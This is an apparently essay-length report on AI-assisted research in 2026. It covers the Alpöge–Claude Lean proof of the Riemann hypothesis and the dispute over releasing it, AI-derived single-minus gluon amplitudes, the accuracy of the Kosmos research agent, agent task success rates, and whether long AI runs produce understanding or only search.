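Alpöge is 34 and has a doctorate from Princeton. As a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might help. He therefore brought much more mathematical knowledge to the work than Jarred Sumner, the non-mathematician who had run Anthropic's August session on the zeta zeros.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the hypothesis. In that version, polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers, and the problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial of degree D that has every solution as a root repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions. If D is 1,000, for example, repeating each root ten times lowers the maximum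 number of solutions from 1,000 to 100.

A root is repeated if the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it was hard to see what could correspond to multiplicity in the original problem.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's account of what happened next. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a "toy setting". He guided the search to the matching case for whole numbers, and from then on Claude did more and more of the work.

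Alpöge singles out a suggestion about theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. In a chain of theta lifts, each lift can stand in for one more repetition of a root. Claude suggested that for a sum over the prime powers up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. The hypothesis also allows an error of roughly √X in that sum, which may be why Alpöge added "what else could it be?" He writes that there were tens of such moments.

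### Six weeks, and an unknown amount of computation

Alpöge's timeline covers the 41 days from 6 October to 16 November. Its first entry is a version of Stepanov's method that Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI's October release. Alpöge says he recognised an argument in that release as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. By 20 October he had settled on the sum over prime powers. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. The order of events is probably more reliable than the descriptions.

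Fayn's *Matematikçiler gelecekten endişeli* (2026), a Turkish news report, asks what else AI might do after solving in six weeks what humanity could not solve in 167 years. But Alpöge, an expert, also worked on the proof during those six weeks. Even if he worked on nothing else for 16 hours a day, he would have spent about 650 hours, or a third of a working year. He was also working on Navier–Stokes, so the real figure is probably lower. The proof also uses much of what people learned in the 167 years, including Stepanov's method and the theory of theta lifts.

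Forecasts give a better idea of how much sooner the proof came. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in 2035, and Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. By those estimates, the proof was 9 to 24 years early. Both allowed for help from AI, so they don't show how long people would have needed without it.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can work out the agent-hours or the cost.

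At ten tokens a line, the 17.4 million lines of code give a rough minimum of 174 million tokens, more than five times the total output of the August zeta run. A single model writing 50 tokens a second would need 40 days to produce them, which leaves almost no time to find the argument. Many agents must have worked in parallel, unless the hardware was much faster or ordinary programs generated much of the code.

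### How much was steering

*用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reports that some commenters said Claude had proved the hypothesis and Alpöge had only set it going. Alpöge's account does not support this. He chose the simpler setting and the ideas to combine, and he knew enough to see when an approach would work. In Anthropic's August run, which had the same goal, Sumner gave mostly encouragement, and the run ended with a proof about 67.2% of the zeros. This is some evidence that expert guidance mattered, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the November work lasted much longer, could draw on OpenAI's October results, and may have used a better model.

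The later part looks much more like extended machine reasoning. Once the right kind of multiplicity had appeared, Alpöge was confident of success but felt "out of my element". The remaining work needed automorphic forms (the highly symmetric functions that theta lifts act on) on larger groups of symmetries, a subject he says he has little mastery of. He could not have directed each step, and he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

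So the proof probably depended on expert guidance at the start and on machine reasoning for most of the technical work. The only evidence for this division is the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. He also thanks 17 people by name, whose contributions are not known in detail. The number theorist Frank Calegari thinks Alpöge may be the best person at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computation.

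Alpöge and Claude went back and forth over the six weeks, so the work was not one long run. The timeline gives dates for ideas but not how long Claude worked on each one.

### Making it readable

Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. He wrote in his note that it had passed 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. He called the version unreadable "slop" and decided not to post it.

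Three days later he called the page count a "joke". In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the material is unnecessary. Even so, reading the whole proof at 20 pages every working day would take about 12 years.

The Lean code was no easier to read, since only one of its files contained comments. Jay (2026) describes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* how volunteers mapped the code. The final argument takes up 6.6% of it, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. The volunteers tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

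Rewriting the proof worked much better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two new editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and is much shorter than the original's final argument alone. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine. Most of the original's 17 million lines therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof.

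| Version | Date | Length | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Checked |
| Alpöge's prose version | Not posted | 60,000 pages | Unreadable, by his own account |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | Leaves 13 statements unproved |
| Readable Lean edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Checked |
| Compact Lean edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Checked |

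Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate uses the original's ratio of code to pages and takes the original to be 250,000 pages long, a figure Alpöge later disowned. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are doubtful because compact code fits more mathematics into each line.

Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, shows how far people had got in explaining the argument two days after the release. It covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers.

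Roughly speaking, this kind of limit is enough because each zero's wave swings both up and down, so a zero to the right of the centre line would eventually push the sum above the limit. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so there can't be one to the left either.

The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves. The Lean proof is complete, so these are gaps in the explanation. Rubinstein also works out the simplest case in full and lists the published results the Lean proof relies on.

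Mathematicians could use the result before anyone had explained the proof. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the hypothesis is true, and theorems that assumed it no longer need the assumption. But Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. On 24 November, Williams thought the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained either.

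A day later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that a full exposition was still to come, as was recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose Millennium Prize Problems include the hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

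### The dispute over releasing it

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Alpöge admits releasing it before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and has promised to study it, speak about it and write it up properly. The release also conflicts with the norm, upheld by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, that authors understand their own arguments. It also fails Tao's test, unless Alpöge could already have given a clear, expert-level talk on the proof.

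The timing added to the suspicion. 听雨 reports that Alpöge uploaded the code a few hours after Anthropic's stock-market listing, which had made him rich. According to Alpöge, the proof came together late on the previous Sunday, and he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He says he was told of a constraint, which he doesn't explain, and could not bear to wait longer than it required. He denies the "obvious cynical view" of the timing. The reaction online was fierce, and he later said he had received a death threat.

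Calegari disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage. He tells his own students that understanding is the goal, and that mathematics isn't a race to prove something first by pressing buttons. But he thinks Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He writes that proof and understanding are "now clearly two quite different things", and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away.

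Calegari also argues that Alpöge is not claiming the traditional kind of credit. He says Alpöge discovered the proof in the literal sense, like someone finding a book in a library, an analogy he takes from Daniel Litt. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the analogy made Alpöge sound too passive, and wrote that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

Alpöge could also have waited, rather than publishing the proof or throwing it away. Five more days would have been enough for a version less than a hundredth as long, if Sernau's group could have produced it as quickly in private. But waiting would have delayed the help of the more than a hundred volunteers who studied the code once it was public, and anyone still trying to prove the hypothesis would have continued without knowing that a proof existed. Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's, was still trying.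 By his own account, his rival 940-page draft, written without AI, was still far from ready on 25 November.

One of Calegari's readers pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although no single person understands the whole proof. The comparison is limited, because the people who wrote each part of that proof understood their own part, whereas much of Alpöge's proof was at first understood by no one. Calegari, whose post ends "Now the work on RH can begin," answers that people can now come to understand the proof by studying it.

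## Twelve-hour runs in physics and data-driven science

Checking a mathematical proof requires no new facts about the physical world. The same is true of some theoretical physics, where the theorist only works out what an accepted theory implies. Most other science depends on measurements, which limits what a long run can settle by reasoning alone.

### An amplitude that was supposed to be zero

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when gluons interact, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a number that gives the probability of each outcome. They usually do this by adding up Feynman diagrams, each showing one way the interaction could happen. Tree-level diagrams are the simplest kind, with no closed loops, but even their number grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, n.

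Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. When two gluons are minus and the rest are plus, almost all the terms in the tree-level amplitude cancel, leaving a single short expression that holds for any number of gluons. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published it in 1986. When only one gluon is minus, the standard argument gives an amplitude of zero.

The argument is based on counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector describing its spin, and every term in the amplitude must pair each vector with another vector or with a momentum. Physicists can choose the vectors so that all pairings between them are zero, so in any nonzero term each vector must be paired with a momentum. Tree diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, too few for all n vectors, so every term is zero.

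In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that this reasoning has a gap. The convenient choice of vectors requires dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the momenta line up in a special way, called the half-collinear regime. The amplitude can be nonzero in that regime.

This alignment needs momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, so no particle collider could test the result directly. Theorists study such cases because they can reveal structure in the theory.

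### The formula and the 12-hour proof

Three of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, already suspected these amplitudes existed. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara had derived a very complicated expression for them that the group could not simplify. They tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, and Strominger said it "just fumbled". Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, later invited him to try the problem on newer models.

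The physicists had worked out the cases of up to six gluons by hand. Apart from some standard factors, each answer is a sum of products of signs (+1 or −1) that depend on the momenta. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro turned these sums into short products for the case where one gluon comes in and all the others go out.

| Gluons | Terms in the general sum | Factors in the short product |
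|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 |

From these four cases, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Here the sign sₘ compares gluon m with the next one, and the sign tₘ compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is +1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they disagree. An amplitude with ten gluons has eight factors, so it is zero if the signs disagree in any of them.

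A pattern that holds in four cases might not hold in others. An internal OpenAI system then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. OpenAI describes the system as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, meaning extra software organised the model's work. OpenAI did not say how many agents or tokens the system used, so the 12 hours measure only elapsed time.

The proof in the paper uses a standard recursion, which builds each amplitude from smaller pieces. It adds up a contribution for every way of dividing the ordered list of outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. With 20 gluons, 19 of them outgoing, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways. The proof shows that any group of two or more gluons contributes zero, so the only division that contributes is the one that puts every gluon in its own group.

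The reason is a fact about averages. Any list of numbers that are not all equal has a gap between two neighboring numbers where the next number is higher than the last and the later numbers have a higher average than the earlier ones, or where both are lower. Each term in a larger group's contribution is a product with one factor for every gap in the list, and the factor at such a gap is zero, so the term is zero.

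The physicists spent a week checking the solution's calculations by hand and writing the paper. They also confirmed that the formula obeys several known rules, including one for what happens as a gluon's energy approaches zero.

The long run mainly contributed the proof, since GPT-5.2 Pro had already proposed the formula. Nobody can say how much human time the two models saved. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that the group might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have solved the problem.

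### How new the result was

Lupsasca called the finding the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI, but he works for OpenAI. Strominger was more modest about the finding itself and expected it to interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics".

OpenAI's announcement includes comments from two physicists who did not write the paper. Nathaniel Craig, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "clearly journal-level research" and was already thinking about its implications for his group. Nima Arkani-Hamed, of the Institute for Advanced Study, had been curious about these processes for about 15 years. He found the simple expressions exciting, but said he had long felt that computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas. He added that this example suited AI especially well. OpenAI chose which comments to publish,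 so they may be more favourable than physicists' views in general.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) also described the result as genuinely new and raised the question of how far the method generalises. That assessment carries some weight coming from a competitor. The method soon worked on a closely related problem. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes giving GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asking for the equivalent in quantum gravity. The resulting paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), relies on the same gap in the standard argument. This is a much easier test than a new problem because the model had a worked example to follow.

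The textbook answer still holds for ordinary momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) derives it again and mentions the nonzero amplitudes as a special case. Guevara and colleagues do not yet know what role these amplitudes play in the full theory, and think an even simpler formula may exist.

The physicists found the gap and calculated the examples, while the models found the pattern and proved it. The models' contribution was narrower than in the unit distance disproof, where the model also had to decide which answer to look for.

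### Kosmos and its shared record

The San Francisco company Edison Scientific introduced Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it an existing dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses.

Earlier systems of this kind lost coherence after a limited number of actions. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) credits its system's longer runs to a shared record called a structured world model. In each cycle, up to ten agents work on separate tasks in parallel. The system adds summaries of their results to the record, then uses it to choose the next tasks. An agent can therefore build on another's finding without reading all the work behind it, much as the coordinator in Anthropic's zeta run relied on its subagents' final messages.

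In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports in which each statement cites either a paper or the code for an analysis. These citations make errors easier to trace but do not prevent them.

To measure accuracy, the researchers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are inferred from the paper's percentages.

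| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations, which are often what a scientist most wants from a report, scored lowest. The sample included only 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

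In one run, Kosmos compared the wiring of neurons in five species. After rescaling, the species' curves lay on top of each other, correctly indicating that the distributions matched. Kosmos then applied a strict statistical test and wrongly concluded that they differed.

Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy, about five would be wrong. A discovery can still be right if some of its claims are wrong, but someone with the right expertise has to find out which ones matter. The researchers acknowledge that this takes a lot of time and that no automated method can do it reliably.

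### Does one run equal six months of research?

Mitchener and colleagues report two estimates of how much human work a run replaces. They calculated the lower one themselves by counting tasks, assuming that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. For an average run, this gives 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about 4.1 months in total. The estimate covers six runs according to the text, but seven according to a figure caption.

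This is the time a person would need to repeat everything Kosmos did, but an expert would probably not read 1,500 papers to answer one question. If 150 were enough, the same calculation would give about 2.1 months.

The higher figure, 6.14 months, comes from academic groups that collaborated on the project and estimated how long the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them. It is the average of seven estimates, which varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 months. Several of the scientists involved also co-wrote the paper, and nobody timed a person doing the same task.

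The groups had relevant experience, because in several cases they had analysed the same data. Kosmos also reproduced three existing human results without reading the papers during the run. On data from cooled mouse brains, for example, it identified the same main chemical change as the original researchers. These cases are good evidence that Kosmos can do real research, but not that a run does exactly six months of work.

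Longer runs produced more, but how much more depends on the measure. According to the collaborators, the number of valuable findings grew linearly up to 20 cycles, the longest run the researchers tested. But the estimated human time only roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. If 20 cycles represent 6.14 months of human work, the first five account for about three months, or 0.6 months per cycle, and the other fifteen for about 0.2 months each. Perhaps the later cycles produced findings at the same rate, but those findings would have taken people less time.

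Because up to ten agents work at once, a twelve-hour run could take around 120 agent-hours. Based on the task count, each agent-hour would then replace about six hours of human work.

### What thinking time cannot shorten

The months in these estimates cover only reading and analysis. In one study, Kosmos investigated why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where signs of Alzheimer's disease appear early, are vulnerable to ageing. It proposed that these neurons lose proteins called flippases, which leads immune cells to remove the neurons. Kosmos analysed the data within hours, but the researchers who collected it needed mice up to 28 months old.

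More reasoning also cannot replace a missing measurement. Kosmos concluded that the cooled mouse brains were recycling certain molecules rather than making new ones. But the dataset recorded only how much of each molecule was present, not how quickly it formed, so Mitchener and colleagues don't regard the conclusion as definitive. Settling the question would take measurements over time.

In another run, Kosmos used genetic data to link a protein called SOD2 to reduced scarring of the heart. It then suggested that a genetic variant might affect the protein by disrupting a site where another molecule binds. Current databases list no predicted binding site at that position, so this explanation is doubtful. Laboratory experiments to test it were still under way when the paper appeared.

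Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics. A computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at negligible cost, often as soon as a model produces it, so a system can try huge numbers of them. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. Their results are also noisy, so a failed experiment does not always mean the hypothesis was wrong.

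A 2026 project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tries to speed up the laboratory as well. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that combines language models with a laboratory robot called Eve to generate hypotheses about brewer's yeast, design experiments and interpret the results. The robot reduces the human work, but testing each hypothesis still depends on living cells growing, which computation can't speed up. Yeast takes about an hour and a half to double even in good conditions, and mice and people grow much more slowly.

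Suppose a project takes 18 months, split into three rounds that each have two months of reading and analysis followed by a four-month experiment. If an AI system cuts each two-month stage to 12 hours, that stage becomes more than a hundred times faster, but the project still takes just over a year.

Better thinking could save more time by making some experiments unnecessary. If the system chose experiments well enough to finish in two rounds, the project would take about eight months. Laboratories can also test several hypotheses at once, if they have the money and no test depends on the result of another. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

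### Famous problems and failed afternoon tasks

Research on AI itself mostly happens on computers, so it avoids many of these delays, but agents still often fail at fairly short tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

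Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a model after training.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% applies to delegated tasks. Researchers may avoid delegating work they expect agents to get wrong, so the rate for all tasks of this length could be lower. They may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, so the rise since March could understate the agents' progress.

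AI can settle a problem that has been open for decades and then fail at an afternoon's work, even though its success rate is much lower on open problems, at about 9% in OpenAI's October release. One correct proof settles a problem permanently, whereas a researcher who needs a piece of code today cares whether the agent can do that particular task.

The amount of effort also differs. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, far more than anyone would use on a routine task. Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 91% of the time. A computer could pick out a correct one if the attempts were written in Lean, but for much research code, a person would have to inspect all four, which could take longer than doing the work.

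Open problems in mathematics are also unusually self-contained. They can be stated in a few lines, and the relevant methods are mostly in print. A task at a company may depend on old code, particular hardware and decisions that nobody wrote down. A colleague who already knows these things might finish in three hours, while an agent has to learn them first. This probably explains part of the difference between monitoring a training run, where the warning signs are often clear, and writing inference code, which has to work with a large existing system.

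When tasks depend on each other, failures compound. At a 46% success rate, agents would complete ten such tasks in a row without help only about 0.04% of the time. The same agents could still save a lot of work if people repaired the failures.

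## Whether longer runs build understanding or only search further

Mathematicians usually want a proof to provide understanding as well as a correct conclusion, and they disagree about whether long AI runs do this. Some think a run only searches, combining known tools in many ways until some combination works. Others think runs sometimes produce understanding that people, or later runs, can use on new problems.

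### How to tell them apart

The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known account of what mathematicians are trying to achieve. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, and rejected the assumption that progress consists of proving theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed reflected people's desire to understand a proof as well as know the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

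*As Thurston Says* contrasts Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose work with computers suggests a very different picture of mathematics. Understanding is also hard to define. According to an essay in Boston Review, the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from the writer's own department, but attempts to define it tend to "retreat into poetry".

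In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) gives an account of understanding that is easier to test. He treats understanding as a set of abilities, so someone who understands a proof can find it again and find others like it. One of his examples uses the fact that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 8² + 1².

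One proof that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². The proof is correct, but the rearrangement looks like luck. The other proof uses the numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and calls a² + b² the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows in one line. This proof also shows where to look next, because replacing i with the square root of −2 gives the same theorem for numbers of the form a² + 2b².

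Avigad deliberately leaves open whether the abilities belong to a student, a research community or a neural network, which means a machine could understand a proof on his account. Thurston was writing about people, so a run could meet Avigad's standard but not Thurston's.

The table lists four signs that would help to distinguish understanding from search.

| Sign | If a run produced understanding | If it only searched |
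|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Someone can restate the argument briefly, so that readers see why each step comes next | Readers can only check it line by line |
| Definitions | Other people adopt concepts from the run | Nobody uses its constructions again |
| The step that matters | Experts can say which step is new and what fails without it | Every step looks equally arbitrary |
| The next problem | Related problems take less work | Related problems take as much work as before |

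Definitions take the longest to judge. Avigad points out that Riemann's work on the zeta function made it possible to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, but Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin did not prove it until 1896, 37 years after Riemann's paper. Nobody knows yet whether concepts from the runs of 2026 will last. A run's effect on the next problem is probably the best sign of understanding, because researchers can measure it.

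### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is the clearest example of a result that looks like pure search.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space using a polynomial for each coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and whether it flips space there. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) reverses it. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses it.

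Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a long list of failed proofs, including attempts by the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner. Computers had confirmed the two-dimensional version for polynomials up to degree 100.

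Alpöge's map works in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that stay unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional version was still open in July. Checking the result takes some calculus and three substitutions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that someone had checked it in Lean by the next morning.

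The counterexample is short enough to need no simplifying, but it explains very little. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that anyone can check that it is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Monash Lens concludes that the difficulty was in searching an enormous space of possible maps.

Trying maps at random would not have worked, though. Even if a search were arbitrarily limited to three-dimensional maps of degree 7 or less, each map would have 360 coefficients. If every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would still be about 10¹⁷² maps. Any successful search has to ignore almost all of them, which takes some knowledge of what a counterexample might look like. Avigad describes understanding as what guides a reasoner when there are far too many options to try. So a good search may depend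 on understanding, even if it produces only a formula.

Whether Fable had this kind of knowledge is unclear. Alpöge had not published his prompt or the model's output when Monash Lens described the result. The model might have found a promising family of maps by reasoning, or Alpöge might have suggested one. The model might also have written a program that did most of the searching.

### Old ideas in new combinations

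Long proofs show more clearly what a run adds. In March, Tao expected that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was an early test of that expectation.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that people were surprised that the proof introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and some of those ideas were his own and Maksym Radziwiłł's. The connection between the ideas was new. The result is weaker than the full hypothesis, but Radziwiłł says the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from it.

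This supports the search view if search just means joining known methods, but by that definition most human mathematics is search too. The unit distance disproof, which Gowers rated highly, also used old tools. Most human papers introduce no new concept, and their authors may still understand the subject very well. The origin of a proof's methods is therefore a poor guide to whether a run produced understanding.

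The quasi-Riemann proof does better on the other signs of understanding. Within two weeks, number theorists understood enough of it to explain how it worked and what followed from it, which was not true of most of the October papers. The October release also helped with the next problem, since Alpöge and Claude started their proof of the full hypothesis from an argument in it. It is too early to judge whether their proof meets Tao's expectation.

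### What training adds

The search view also has experimental support from work on how models learn to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their base models, which had not undergone reinforcement learning. They gave both many attempts at the same questions and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded.

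The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt per question, but with enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more questions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already write, and had narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve.

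A made-up case with two questions shows how this can happen. The base model solves each question 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per question, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per question, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

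Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, replied that training in earlier experiments had ended too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, they found no new ability, which matched what Yue and colleagues had found.

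These results are fairly consistent with each other. Short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and long training on unfamiliar tasks can add new ones. Neither study settles the question for the models of 2026, because both used open-weight models, and outsiders cannot run the same comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude without their base models.

Making a solution more likely can also matter a great deal in a long proof, because improvements at each step multiply. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. In a sense the base model could already write the proof, but it would need about 10²⁰ attempts, too many for anyone to ever see it succeed. If training raises the rate to 80%, about 87 attempts are enough.

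The dispute is also about training, which ends before a run begins, so the model's weights stay fixed during the run. A longer run could still work out something new, just as a person can prove a new theorem without first learning new facts.

### Results that people could build on

Some AI results have given people new ideas. In October 2025, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and keeps improving the best ones, to look for Bruhat intervals with a large d-invariant. Swapping cards in a deck leads from one order to another, and a Bruhat interval is the set of orders that lie between two given ones. The d-invariant measures how complicated an interval is.

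AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that Jordan Ellenberg then noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group worked out what those lines did and found that the intervals formed hypercubes (cubes in higher dimensions), which nobody had asked for. Geordie Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

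This case supports both views. AlphaEvolve was designed to search, and it found a good object without any sign of having identified it as a hypercube. People supplied that understanding afterwards, but they could do so because the program was short enough to study, which is rarely true of a 60-page proof.

Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, describes a case in which an AI model's explanation helped. He and his colleagues were studying the ways of placing a sphere inside certain other spaces. They asked a system based on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case, and it gave a clear proof that revealed a structure they had not seen and showed them how a much more general argument should work. They sketched that argument and the model filled in the details, after which Vakil was no longer sure whose idea it was.

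AI can also correct beliefs that have kept people from looking. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. One of them, Engel, expects "a little bit of a zoo" as people generalise the construction.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be the best test of whether people adopt concepts from a run. It introduced a new kind of code. Dana Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable but told Aaronson that there was a lot to learn from it. OpenAI's model had also proved the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture. If researchers use the code on other problems, that will be good evidence that the run built understanding, but if they only ever cite the theorem, the proof will look more like a lucky find.

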